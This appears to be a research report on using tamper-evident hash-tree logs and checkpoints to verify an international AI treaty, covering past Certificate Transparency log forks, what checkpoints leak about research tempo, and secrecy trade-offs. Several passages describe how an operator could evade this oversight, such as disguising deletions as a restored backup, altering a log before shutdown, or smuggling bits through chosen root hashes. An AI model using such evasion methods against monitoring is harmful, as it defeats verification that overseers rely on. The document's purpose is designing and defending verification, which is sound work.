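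The only break-in on Ayer's list happened at another DigiCert log in May 2020. Attackers exploited a flaw in the software that managed the log's servers and may have obtained the log's signing key. DigiCert announced this itself.

None of the four conflicts was an attack, but this doesn't mean a fork in a treaty log would probably be an accident too. Ayer's list contains only failures that someone noticed, and a company that runs a certificate log has much less to gain from a secret second version than a government hiding banned research would.

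### What outsiders would miss without the entries

Most of these discoveries depended on data that a treaty would probably withhold. Ayer's monitor downloads the entries and calculates the roots from them, so it doesn't need the operator's help to detect a false root. The table gives estimates of what people would have noticed with only checkpoints and consistency proofs, based on how hash trees work.

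| Failure | Cause | Visible without the entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Izenpe, 2016 | Test log shared the live log's key | Conflicting checkpoints, for anyone who looked at both logs |
| Venafi, 2017 | Old backup restored | A smaller tree and a failed consistency proof, for anyone who fetched a checkpoint in the right two minutes |
| TrustAsia, 2020 | Test machine connected to the live system | A much smaller tree and a failed consistency proof |
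| DigiCert, 2020 | Break-in | Nothing, unless the thief signed a conflicting checkpoint and someone received it |
| Yeti 2022, 2021 | One flipped bit | Nothing |

Outsiders would have missed the Yeti fault because the wrong hash became a permanent part of the tree, and every later checkpoint was consistent with it. Only someone who compared the entry with the tree could find the mismatch. An inspector who asked for that entry under a treaty would find that its inclusion proof failed, and might well suspect that the operator had altered the record.

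A treaty log would also have no equivalent of the website owner. Facebook noticed the strange certificates because it knew what it had ordered. At a data center, only the operator, and perhaps a customer renting the chips, knows which workloads ran, and neither has much reason to report a missing or misleading entry. Outsiders could therefore watch only the log's behavior. Web monitors have done this part of the job best, though a handful of people did most of it.

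### Before calling a treaty log forked

These cases suggest several checks that an analyst should make before accusing an operator in public.

1. Check both signatures against the operator's published key, and make sure that both checkpoints carry the same log name.
2. Rule out an old checkpoint. McGee (2024), in *get-sth inconsistent in nimbus2024 ?*, saw a log return older checkpoints with smaller trees and suspected that its servers were out of step. That is untidy, but it isn't a fork if a consistency proof connects the older checkpoint to the newer one.
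3. Save both branches, including any failed proof and a note of when and from where each item came, and ask other observers what they have. Google's staff had no record of Venafi's bad branch, so they asked for one on the mailing list. Roeckx had downloaded its entries 24 seconds after the bad checkpoint appeared.
4. Have someone else repeat the calculation with different software. TrustAsia's operator began by asking Ayer how he had reached his result, and he pointed to a public program that anyone could run.
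5. Ask the operator about outages, restored backups, test systems and hardware faults, and compare the answer with the checkpoints. After a restored backup, for example, the tree should shrink to roughly its size when the operator made the backup.

Outsiders could not test for a flipped bit themselves. Ayer could because he had the hash of the entry, but one wrong bit at the bottom of a tree changes the root completely, and nobody can work backward from the root to find the error. Inspectors with access to the entries would have to run the test and publish the result.

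Working out when a log forked may also require the operator's help. Ayer at first expected to accept a checkpoint that Venafi had signed at 18:42, several hours before the fault. After Venafi released its records, he concluded that the last point at which all monitors agreed was two hours earlier.

### Accident or excuse

An operator who wanted to delete six entries could wait for a real outage and deliberately restore an old backup, and the checkpoints would look like Venafi's. The engineers who discussed that case disagreed about how much the cause should matter. Ben Laurie of Google, who co-wrote the standard for these logs, argued that Venafi had met the intent of the system if every certificate was eventually in the log. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, objected that every browser and monitor would then need a way to recognize forgivable errors. Ayer, whose later list counts the failure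 as fatal, added that a signed checkpoint never goes away, so the bad one would set off alarms for as long as anyone relied on the log.

Chrome treats nearly every log failure as if it were deliberate because, as O'Brien (2020) explains in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, it cannot tell accidental misbehavior from intentional. This rule causes little disruption on the web because each certificate carries promises from several logs and keeps working when one of them closes.

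A treaty could not apply the rule so easily. Shutting a data center over a failed disk would be expensive, and a public charge of cheating could damage the treaty even if later withdrawn. Each site could instead keep two logs, with separate keys and machines. If one log forked, inspectors would use the other to re-examine the period the fork covered before anyone decided whether the operator had cheated. Independent copies have already helped in this way on the web. *Oak 2022*, an incident report on a Let's Encrypt log, describes wrong timestamps left by a database migration in December 2021. The operator did not notice them until Cloudflare reported some. Google had mirrored the log before the migration, and its copy still had the original times.

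Better design would prevent many false alarms. Ayer estimates that three changes, including software that refuses to run two logs with one key, would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the 23 failures. Witnesses should also help, judging by how they work. A witness that had countersigned Venafi's checkpoint for 90,167 entries would have refused to sign the later one for 90,161. The mistake would still have been on record, but anybody who required countersignatures would have ignored the bad branch.

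### Forged checkpoints

If a checkpoint might be a forgery, outsiders may have only the operator's word for what happened. In *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD* (2017), the operator of a Chinese log had to explain a signed promise to include a certificate that was not in the log. It considered a stolen key and a program error, checked its own servers, and concluded that a program error was the cause.

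A weakness in the signature method could let someone forge checkpoints without stealing a key. An operator could then dismiss even real evidence as fake. Copies that several independent bodies had saved and dated before the weakness became known would still be good evidence. A treaty could also require witnesses to countersign with a different type of signature from the operator's, so that breaking one algorithm would not be enough to forge both.

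### Who would pay for the watching

Monitoring the web's certificate logs means processing a large amount of data. Li and colleagues calculated that from June 2018 even the smallest useful set of logs grew by about 28 gigabytes a day, and all the active logs by about 44. They concluded that most website owners could not monitor the logs themselves. One monitoring service had left some certificates unprocessed for more than a year.

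Treaty checkpoints would need very little storage. If a checkpoint with its countersignatures and consistency proof takes up two kilobytes, a site that signs one every hour produces about 18 megabytes a year. A volunteer with a laptop could store the checkpoints of a thousand sites. The main expense would be staff to investigate alerts, keep the software running for decades and respond to the operator's lawyers.

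On the web, companies cover these costs because monitoring helps their other business. Cloudflare, for instance, offers email alerts for new certificates (*Certificate Transparency Monitoring*). Companies can stop whenever they like, however. In 2016, soon after the fb.com incident, Facebook promised to make its monitoring tool free for everyone, but Meta's developer notice *Version 24.0* (2025) set October 17, 2025 as the date for removing the tool's last public connections.

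Monitors also stop watching logs that seem to be finished. *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* describes a log that was due to shut down in January 2022. It briefly came back and published 1,780 more entries, which no monitor had been able to read for seven days. Services that had stopped watching after the shutdown notice missed them, and so did a mirror run by Google. An operator under a treaty might take advantage of this by altering its log in the last weeks before a site closes.

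Treaty monitors would have no customers, so their funding would have to come from universities, foundations or the treaty's own budget. If the states parties paid, they could cut off a group that embarrassed them, unless the treaty fixed the funding for years in advance. Paying for only one group would also be risky, since Google missed the fork in Venafi's log even with two monitors running.

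## What do checkpoints and proofs give away?

Anyone who collects a site's checkpoints learns how many entries the activity log gains and when, without reading any of them. Proofs reveal somewhat more. An inclusion proof dates a particular entry, and if the log is carelessly designed, both kinds of proof could help people guess what an entry contains. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a proposed standard for private logs such as records of what AI agents have done, states that a checkpoint reveals the log's size and cadence "and nothing else", which is nearly true but leaves out a few things that would matter under a treaty.

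### Reading a checkpoint field by field

The table lists what an observer could learn from each item. Its entries are inferred from the published formats for internet logs, since there is no treaty log to examine.

| Item | What one shows | What a series shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log name | The site, and usually the operator | The number of sites, and when one opens or closes |
| Tree size | All entries since the log began | Entries per hour |
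| Root hash | Normally nothing | Nothing beyond what the tree sizes show |
| Operator's signature | The key in use | Which sites share a key, and when an operator changes it |
| Countersignatures | Which witnesses take part, and when each one signed | Delays, outages and perhaps working hours |
| Inclusion proof | One entry's position, and the tree size | How many entries separate two known ones |
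| Consistency proof | Two tree sizes and some hashes | More hashes |

The tree size gives away the most, because subtracting one hour's figure from the next gives the number of new entries.

Log names identify sites because operators have to give each log a different name. *tlog checkpoint*, a copy of the specification for internet checkpoints, recommends a name that looks like a web address, which would normally include the operator's domain. The number of names equals the number of sites if each site keeps one log, but it would be higher if sites kept a second log as a backup.

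An ordinary checkpoint has no date, but each countersignature includes a time, and anyone who checks the log every few minutes can see when a new checkpoint appears. These times reveal working hours if an employee starts the signing process by hand or if the operator signs only when there is something new to sign, but they reveal little if a machine signs every hour.

Tree sizes can show when people work even if the signing times don't. Human researchers start fewer jobs at night, on weekends and on national holidays, so a few weeks of hourly sizes could show which time zone the staff work in. AI agents can work at any hour, so if a log's growth stopped dipping every weekend, that might suggest that agents had taken over more of the work, although automatic job scheduling would have the same effect.

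Each checkpoint in Mih's format includes its time of issue and the size of the previous checkpoint, so an observer can tell from a single checkpoint how many entries the operator has added since the last one. In the simpler internet format, this takes two checkpoints. The operator must also declare the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints. Mih requires this so that a missing checkpoint can be detected, but it also reveals outages to everyone who receives the checkpoints.

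Another of Mih's rules is that the operator should add an entry when the activity happens, because an operator who waited until the end of the month could choose what to include. By keeping the log close to real activity, the rule makes the log better evidence and the tree size a more accurate measure of research tempo.

How much the tree size reveals also depends on what the log is for. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for packaging these proofs, gives the example of a log that stores only notices of security breaches. Anyone who receives a proof for one notice learns how many breaches came before it. Under a treaty, a general activity log would mix large and small jobs, so its size would be hard to interpret. A separate log for accidents, or for training runs above a legal limit, would give outsiders an exact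 count of those events.

### What an inclusion proof adds

An inclusion proof has to reveal the entry's position, because the person checking it must know the order in which to join the hashes. In the six-entry log from the first section, the inspector checking the third entry puts h4 to the right of h3, then h12 to the left of the result, which gives R4, then h56 to the right of R4. Only the third entry has this pattern of right, left and right, so an operator couldn't hide the position just by leaving the number out. In Steele and colleagues' standard, every inclusion proof includes both the position and the tree size.

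Anyone who has the entry's position and the series of checkpoints can work out when the entry was added. The invented log held one million entries when its surge began. The checkpoint 33 hours into the surge covers 1,099,000 entries and the next covers 1,102,000, so the operator must have added entry number 1,100,000 between the two. With one checkpoint a day, an observer could date the entry only to the day.

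Proofs can also reveal the research tempo to people who never see the checkpoints. Suppose a company rents chips at the site and receives an inclusion proof as a receipt for each job. One of its jobs is at position 400,000 on a Monday, and another is at position 568,000 the following Monday. The company can tell that the site logged 168,000 entries that week, or 1,000 an hour, nearly all of them for other customers or the operator. To keep the tempo secret, a treaty that restricted checkpoints to the states parties would also have to restrict these receipts or change what they contain.

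### Guessing an entry from its hash

A proof for one entry can include the hash of another. The inclusion proof for the third entry begins with h4, the hash of the fourth entry alone. A consistency proof that starts from any odd number of entries also contains the hashes of individual entries. For example, the proof from five entries to six includes h5 and h6.

Sometimes the checkpoints alone are enough to check a guess at an entry. Suppose only one entry is added in an hour, taking the log from four entries to five. The new root is the hash of the old root, R4, joined to the hash of the fifth entry, h5. Anyone with both checkpoints can therefore guess the fifth entry, hash the guess, join it to R4, hash the pair and compare the result with the new root.

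This works only if the entry has few enough possible values that someone can try them all. Suppose an entry records one of 12 cluster sizes, a duration of up to a day in whole minutes, and one of ten types of workload. That allows 172,800 combinations (12 × 1,440 × 10), which a laptop can hash in under a second. If the entry also records a start time to the second, and the hour is known, the number rises to about 622 million, which would take the laptop a few minutes.

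The operator can prevent guessing by mixing a long random value into each entry before hashing it. *SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020), a system for phone backups protected by a short PIN, uses this method. When a user asks to restore a backup, the phone hashes the details of the request together with random data, and the log stores the result next to the username.

But the random value must stay secret. In SafetyPin, someone who controls the data center and watches a user restore a backup can learn a hash of the user's PIN combined with a public random value. A six-digit PIN has only a million possibilities, so the attacker can try each one with the known value. Dauterman and colleagues suggest hiding that value by splitting it among several secure devices. An operator under a treaty would likewise have to store the random value for each entry and give it only to inspectors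 entitled to read the entry.

The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft design for logs of messaging apps' encryption keys, similarly gives an outside auditor only a hidden version of each user's key. A function that needs the operator's private key disguises the account names, so the auditor can't test guesses about them. The auditor still learns how many changes the operator made to the log, in what order and at roughly what times.

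### The surge in numbers

In the invented log, the surge from 1,000 to 3,000 entries an hour adds 240,000 entries over five days. Whether an outsider would notice depends on how much the hourly count normally varies.

If entries arrive independently at a steady average rate, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a count strays from its average, is the square root of that average. For an average of 1,000 entries an hour, this is about 32, so roughly two hours in three would have between 968 and 1,032 entries. The first checkpoint of the surge shows 3,000, which is about 63 standard deviations above the average (2,000 / 31.6) and far too high to be chance.

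Much smaller changes would show up too. If an analyst investigates any count more than three standard deviations above average, 95 extra entries in a single hour would be enough to cross the threshold, a rise of less than 10%. That threshold would produce a dozen or so false alarms a year with hourly checkpoints. Over five days, the expected count is 120,000 with a standard deviation of about 346, so a sustained rise of less than 1% would be enough.

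Real sites are unlikely to be this regular. A researcher can start 500 experiments with one command, and one AI agent can start many others. If the standard deviation of the hourly count were 300 instead of 32, the surge would still be almost seven standard deviations above normal in its first hour, but the smallest rise the analyst could detect over five days would go from under 1% to about 8%. It would be larger still if busy hours tended to follow one another.

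Less frequent checkpoints would hide the hour when the surge began, but not the surge itself. A daily checkpoint would show 72,000 new entries instead of the usual 24,000, which is about 310 standard deviations above the mean under the Poisson assumption.

### What an analyst could infer, and what not

A sudden rise in the logging rate that lasts five days could well be a campaign of experiments. If the rate had climbed in the three weeks before each of an operator's last four product launches, another climb would suggest that a fifth launch was coming. Two sites whose logs speed up in the same hour may be working on one project.

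A sharp fall in a log's growth is harder to interpret. It could mean a pause in research, possibly one that the treaty had ordered, or a technical fault. Checkpoints would help somewhat, because an idle site can keep signing checkpoints that show the same log size, while a site without power can't sign any.

All these inferences assume that each entry represents about the same amount of work. Suppose each of the 3,000 entries in an hour of the surge records a one-minute job on eight chips. Together, those jobs use 400 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). A single training run on 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours, 18,000 times as much, and could appear in the log as one entry.

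Such a run might even slow the log's growth by occupying chips that would otherwise have handled thousands of small jobs. An analyst who used the rate of new entries to measure research would then report a pause during the site's largest experiment of the year. The analyst could just as easily report a surge that never happened if a software update split every agent session into three entries, tripling the rate without any change in the work.

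The usefulness of the tree size would therefore depend on how the treaty defined an entry. If the rules required one entry for every chip-hour, the tree size would be a running total of the computing the site had used. If an entry could cover a minute's work or a month's, outsiders could still see changes in the rate of new entries, but they would need other information to explain them. Outsiders would probably know which definition applied, because the treaty's text would normally be public.

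### Leaks through what entries contain

Certificate Transparency publishes every entry, and many of the leaks researchers have found there come from names in the entries. Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, searched the website names in nearly all known certificates. They found that the media company Discovery had obtained a certificate on October 25, 2017 for an internal address containing "samsungtv". The certificate revealed the project eight months before Discovery released its app for Samsung televisions on June 27, 2018. Other certificates identified more than 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security service.

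Roberts and Levin also found internal Google addresses that appeared to belong to 34 projects. The number of addresses gave some idea of scale. Google's cloud computing service had 674, while a project called "hoverboard" had two. A treaty log with closed entries would contain no readable names, so outsiders could not discover a project this way unless operators put project names into the names of their logs.

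Outsiders also read public logs quickly. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, tested this with a honeypot, a decoy for studying attackers. They created 11 random website names that nobody was likely to guess, and revealed them only by obtaining certificates, which then appeared in the public logs. The first lookup of each name came between 73 seconds and just over three minutes after logging. The first attempt to connect to the site came about one to two hours after logging for nine of the names, and days after for the other two.

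One machine that found the decoys through the logs tried 30 entry points on the researchers' servers, probably with malicious intent. That kind of attack depends on the names, so treaty checkpoints would not enable it. Observers could well react as quickly to a treaty log, because a program that follows checkpoints is easy to write. If the operator of the invented site published a checkpoint every hour, foreign analysts could know about the surge within minutes of the first checkpoint that showed it.

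### Leaks through volume and timing

Other information would still leak if the contents were secret. Roberts and Levin measured the growth of seven websites that obtained a separate certificate for each user. They dated each username by its first certificate and counted how many had appeared by each date. They found more than 130,000 usernames in total, and brief periods of exponential growth.

Roberts and Levin needed the website names to separate one website's certificates from another's and to avoid counting a renewal as a new user. A treaty log would cover a single site, so outsiders would not need names to separate its entries from another site's. They could plot the log's growth from the tree sizes alone, but they could not remove repeated or trivial entries. Roberts and Levin also discuss a proposal to hide parts of website names behind cryptographic commitments, which would conceal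 most of what they found, though they note that timing could still leak information.

Missing entries in a log can also reveal information. *Certifiably vulnerable* (2023), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a search for websites that had renewed their certificates regularly and then stopped. The researchers suspected that nobody was maintaining these sites any more. In one test, 69% of the sites with expired certificates had a 2018 flaw in the web server Apache, compared with 49% of a control group.

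That difference supports the inference, but a 2021 flaw in another web server, Nginx, affected 89% of the expired group and 87% of the control group. A missed renewal was therefore weak evidence about any one website. A treaty log that stopped growing would likewise be weak evidence, and an observer would have far fewer sites to compare.

SafetyPin comes closer to a treaty log because its designers tried to hide the contents. The system records every attempt to restore a backup, so users can find out if someone else has tried to open theirs. Dauterman and colleagues would replace usernames with random device identifiers. They admit that the log would still reveal when and how often users restore backups, and that a company might not want to publish this. They hope companies will make their logs public, but think some may share them only with a few chosen auditors, or with nobody.

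In that design, restricting access to the log reduces transparency somewhat but preserves the security guarantees, because thousands of secure devices in the data centers check the log themselves. Under a treaty, the states parties would have to check it.

The IETF draft on key logs for messaging apps also treats volume as sensitive. It says that companies expect to control information about how many users they have, how often new users join and how often existing users change their details. The draft lets companies hide these figures with padding (dummy entries), and Mih allows padding for the same reason.

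None of this evidence comes from someone who had only tree sizes. Roberts and Levin read the names, and the SafetyPin and IETF documents describe a risk that their designers foresaw, not an incident. But outsiders could almost certainly work out a rate of activity from checkpoints, because it takes only subtraction. They would be likely to go wrong in explaining why the rate changed.

### How GitHub separates public from private

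GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, keeps some signatures out of a public log. It offers signed records, called attestations, that show where and how someone built a piece of software. According to GitHub's *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024), GitHub keeps every attestation in its own store, but also writes only those from public repositories to Rekor, a public log run by the open-source project Sigstore.

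GitHub's *Artifact attestations* explains that private repositories use a separate signing service with no transparency log. This hides the contents of private attestations, and also their number and timing, which a public log of their hashes would have revealed. A timestamping service still countersigns each private attestation, so its holder can show when it was signed. But nobody can use a public log to check whether GitHub has deleted a private attestation or issued a conflicting one.

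An attestation names the organization, the repository and the event that started the build. Those details alone would justify keeping it private, so this arrangement doesn't prove that GitHub considered timing sensitive. A treaty that copied the private half of GitHub's system would have to add a log for the states parties, because without one even the inspectors could not detect rewritten entries.

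## Would research tempo be news to anyone, and to whom?

Research tempo would be news mainly to commercial competitors, investors and states outside the treaty. A government's main rival would usually know it already, because the rival would have signed the treaty and would receive the checkpoints.

### Who would learn something new

Suppose the United States and China are both parties and each receives the other's checkpoints. If an American site goes from 1,000 entries an hour to 3,000, Chinese officials can see the jump in the tree sizes. Withholding the checkpoints from the public hides the jump only from people outside the two governments, and even that protection is unreliable because Chinese officials could tell Chinese AI companies about it. The American company's domestic competitors would still not know.

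The table shows what each audience would gain from publication. Its entries are inferences from what checkpoints contain.

| Audience | Has the checkpoints under parties-only access | What a public copy would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main rival, if it is a party | Yes | Nothing about tempo |
| States outside the treaty | No | Hourly activity at named sites |
| Competing companies | Only if a government passes them on | Possible warning of a launch or a large project |
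| Investors | No | A rough sign of how busy a company's sites are |
| Criminals | No | Quiet hours, and weeks when an interruption would hurt most |
| Researchers and journalists | No | A rate to compare with official claims |

Investors already care about news of a company's research tempo. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) He also announced a 14-day wait before a new model could help improve the next one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on Reuters.

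Nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay, and a log would not have explained why a month was quiet. But a postponed training run matters to shareholders. Under parties-only access, officials and inspectors would know about a slowdown before investors did, and some might trade on it. Publishing every checkpoint at a fixed hour would remove that advantage.

Criminals would probably gain least. An extortionist might want to strike when a site is busiest or when its staff are away, and hourly tree sizes would help identify both times. But weekends and holidays are easy to look up, and breaking into the site is much harder than choosing the day.

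### When a state would still object

A state would have a much stronger objection if its main rival had not joined. If the United States and its allies signed a treaty that China refused, public checkpoints would give China hourly figures on research in every state that had accepted limits, and those states would get none from China in return. Even if both powers joined, a smaller party with an enemy outside the treaty might object for the same reason.

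A rival that is party to the treaty might also lack the tree sizes. The treaty could let foreign inspectors read checkpoints only at the site and report home only whether the log was consistent. Their government would then have no series of tree sizes to study until someone published one.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes. If a military site's log sped up in the days before an operation, an enemy outside the treaty could learn to treat a surge as a warning. Limiting access to treaty parties would still give rivals inside the treaty the same warning, so a government worried about this might refuse to keep a log at that site at all. The report's best practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where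 possible. If states did this, a treaty could publish the checkpoints of commercial sites and set separate rules for military ones.

Some governments might object to publication because of their own voters. A ministry that had announced a pause in research would not want journalists to see the log growing as fast as ever, though outsiders would consider that a good reason to publish.

### What outsiders can already see

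Outsiders can already learn a lot about the location and size of AI data centers. Baker and colleagues write that satellite images, including infrared ones, could help find hidden data centers, as could suppliers' documents, news reports and social media posts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds customs records and electricity use, which is directly related to the amount of computing. A site its operator had declared under a treaty would be even easier to find, and in some countries anyone can read its building permits.

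These sources reveal much less about what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues write that states can use their own means to learn in broad terms about each other's activities, such as investments in computing or power. But states have no reliable way to learn the details of another state's computing.

Power use, for example, can stay level while research falls sharply. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies slow down by moving chips from research to other work. In an example from their blog post of the same title (2026), such a move cuts research that makes AI more capable from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The idle share stays at 7%.

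At a site with 100,000 chips, 93,000 would therefore be busy both before and after this research fell by 70%. The power draw might change somewhat, because different jobs load the chips differently, but it would give little sign of the drop.

A checkpoint might not reveal the fall either. If the log covered all work at the site and had one entry for every chip-hour, it would grow by 93,000 entries an hour throughout. If each entry instead recorded one job of any length, the log might grow faster, because customers' requests tend to be short. Only a separate log for research on more capable AI would clearly show the change, because its growth would drop from 64,000 chip-hours an hour to 19,000. The secrecy objection is therefore strongest against a log that covers only research.

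Company accounts indicate research tempo less precisely than power use does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure, which rose fourfold from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026. The paper points out that spending is not the same as physical computing. A quarterly total also cannot show a surge that lasts five days.

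AI companies have recently begun to publish some of their internal research data. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote, "Labs rarely share this kind of data."

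Other people immediately studied the new charts for clues. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, identified three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, the newest less than five weeks old. Anthropic has also published estimates of the share of its code that Claude writes and the share of its research that Claude leads, but these shares can rise even in a month when research slows.

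A company that announces when it will start pretraining, as Anthropic did, reveals more about its plans than a tree size could. But Anthropic chose what to announce and when, while an operator under a treaty would have to publish its checkpoints even in weeks when it would rather not.

### Real figures have surprised people

When Anthropic released real figures, some outsiders found that their estimates had been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that people generally overestimate how much computing the company uses to train its models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

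The statement led at least one analyst to revise his estimates. In a discussion of the figures on the forum LessWrong, started by *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he said that 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips might be closer than his earlier guess for a group of Claude models, which was 3 × 10²⁶ operations each, or roughly the work of 50,000 chips. He also noted that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the largest ones might still have used more. Others reasoned that if a leading model needs so little computing, a secret project with unmonitored chips could build a dangerous one sooner than treaty designers had assumed.

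OpenAI's figures revealed that progress had sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes them for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The faster decline had lasted about nine months before OpenAI published the data.

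Neither disclosure is direct evidence about tree sizes, because both concern the models that research produced, not how much research took place. They do suggest that outsiders know little about what happens inside AI companies, so real figures on activity would probably be news too. But the figures would be hard to interpret. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR put the acceleration at between four and ten times, but measures of what the models could do had not sped up to match. Researchers still disagree about why, and an analyst who had only tree sizes would have even less evidence.

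Both companies expected their competitors to benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. McCandlish also accepted that disclosure was a competitive disadvantage but thought it worthwhile. Executives may have reasons to play up this disadvantage, but it is plausible, and a company that had not volunteered would probably resist disclosing.

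### What each view of secrecy would mean for checkpoints

Several groups have argued about how much secrecy AI research needs. They mostly discuss locations, algorithms and the use of computing, so applying their views to checkpoints requires inference.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that countries will probably have to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials. Each country would report where its data centers are, and a central regulator would keep a register of the chips. Scher and Thiergart also see an advantage in chips that can prove their general location without revealing the exact one. Applying the same caution to activity logs would mean giving checkpoints to the regulator and the states parties, but not to the public.

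But a tree size does not help anyone find a building or steal a chip. A treaty could hide locations by publishing checkpoints under code names, such as "Site 14". This would protect a site only until observers linked its code name to a place. If a storm cut the power to a known data center at 2 p.m., and Site 14 stopped adding entries at the same time, observers could permanently link the code name to that data center.

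The nuclear comparison also supports sharing sensitive facts with a rival. Under three arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that the secrecy problem was manageable. That precedent counters a government's objection to sharing checkpoints with the other parties, but it doesn't settle whether the public should have them.

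Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness a state needs to prove its compliance is believed to make it less secure. They call this the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Since states prove their compliance mainly to one another, a government that took this view could say that parties-only checkpoints are open enough. Publishing the checkpoints would expose it further, though it would also provide a safeguard in case parties stopped checking. Harack and colleagues want hardware and computing methods that let states check that rules are being followed while keeping sensitive details private, so they might prefer a log that hid its tree size to one that was closed.

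Dean and Larsen want much more disclosure. They propose that each AI company log all its computing work and sort it into two categories, research on more capable AI and other uses. The company would then publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as not making AI more capable. They argue in a blog post that this would let "competitors and the public" trust a company that said it was slowing down.

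A company that accepted this would have less reason to hide its checkpoints, but it could still object to hourly figures. If the invented site's five-day surge fell within one two-week period, the total for that period would be 576,000 entries instead of 336,000. Outsiders would see a 71% rise but not the days it happened. The example disclosures also give percentages without totals. If every entry stood for one chip-hour, anyone could combine a published share of 64% with the log's growth to calculate how much computing went into research.

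Checkpoints would in turn make the disclosures more reliable. Dean and Larsen warn that executives might deceive the public, or that people inside a company might conspire without its leaders knowing. If the company published a checkpoint of its database with each disclosure, nobody could change the records before an audit without the auditor noticing. This would require a checkpoint only every two weeks, not every hour.

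Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, is less insistent on publication. He argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, other than switching off the chips, requires auditors to verify how companies use their computing. Public disclosure would be ideal, he writes, but "isn't as necessary". On that view, parties-only checkpoints would be acceptable as long as auditors had access to them.

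Lifland's post appears on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which has also proposed Plan A, a deal under which the United States and China would jointly regulate AI development. The group's AI 2040 work compares four levels of openness. The table lists them and adds what each might mean for checkpoints. The leak figures are the group's very rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak.

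| Proposal | What may leave the research data centers | Share of algorithms leaked | Likely rule for checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except model weights and some data | About 67% | Public |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, model weights, and the researchers themselves | About 47% | Public if both governments agree |
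| Algorithmic security | Model weights | About 14% | Kept inside the site |
| Shutdown of large-scale AI research | Little, as there is no large-scale research to report | No estimate | Public |

The group prefers total research transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. If anyone could examine the research, regulators would not need to rely on the companies for expert advice, and governments would find it harder to abuse their power. A state that had agreed to publish its algorithms would have little reason to object to publishing tree sizes. Under filtered transparency, by contrast, American and Chinese auditors would work inside the sites, and both governments would have to approve each checkpoint, as they would any other report.

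Under algorithmic security, an operator could leak secrets even through a checkpoint. They could try different random values in the newest entry until the root hash began with 20 chosen bits, which takes about a million attempts on average. With one checkpoint an hour, they could smuggle out about 22 kilobytes a year. That is far too little for a model's weights, but enough for several pages describing an algorithm. The site would therefore have to keep its checkpoints inside, or let someone else choose the random values.

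A shutdown would remove the reason to keep research tempo secret, because there would be no lawful large-scale research to protect. It would also create a reason to disclose it, since a research log that kept growing would be grounds for inspecting the site. But an operator that broke the ban would probably not log the work, so a log that stopped growing would be little evidence of compliance.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures, would welcome total research transparency but doubts it is achievable. METR currently has to justify in advance each piece of company information it wants to publish. If the research were open, outside scientists could examine it first and decide later what mattered. But companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system that relies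 on outside auditors.

Checkpoints would be among the easier records to publish under such a system, because an honest operator's checkpoints contain no algorithms. A treaty could also make publication the default, so that an operator that wanted an exception for one site would have to explain what harm publishing its tree sizes could do.

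## Can research tempo be hidden while forks stay visible?

Yes, an operator can do this with little overhead by gathering each hour's entries into a batch and publishing one root hash for the batch. Outsiders then see a log that grows by exactly one item an hour, however busy the site is, and they can still detect a fork or a change to an earlier hour's entries. Adding random dummy entries works much less well, and publishing late delays the detection of tampering as much as it delays the disclosure of tempo.

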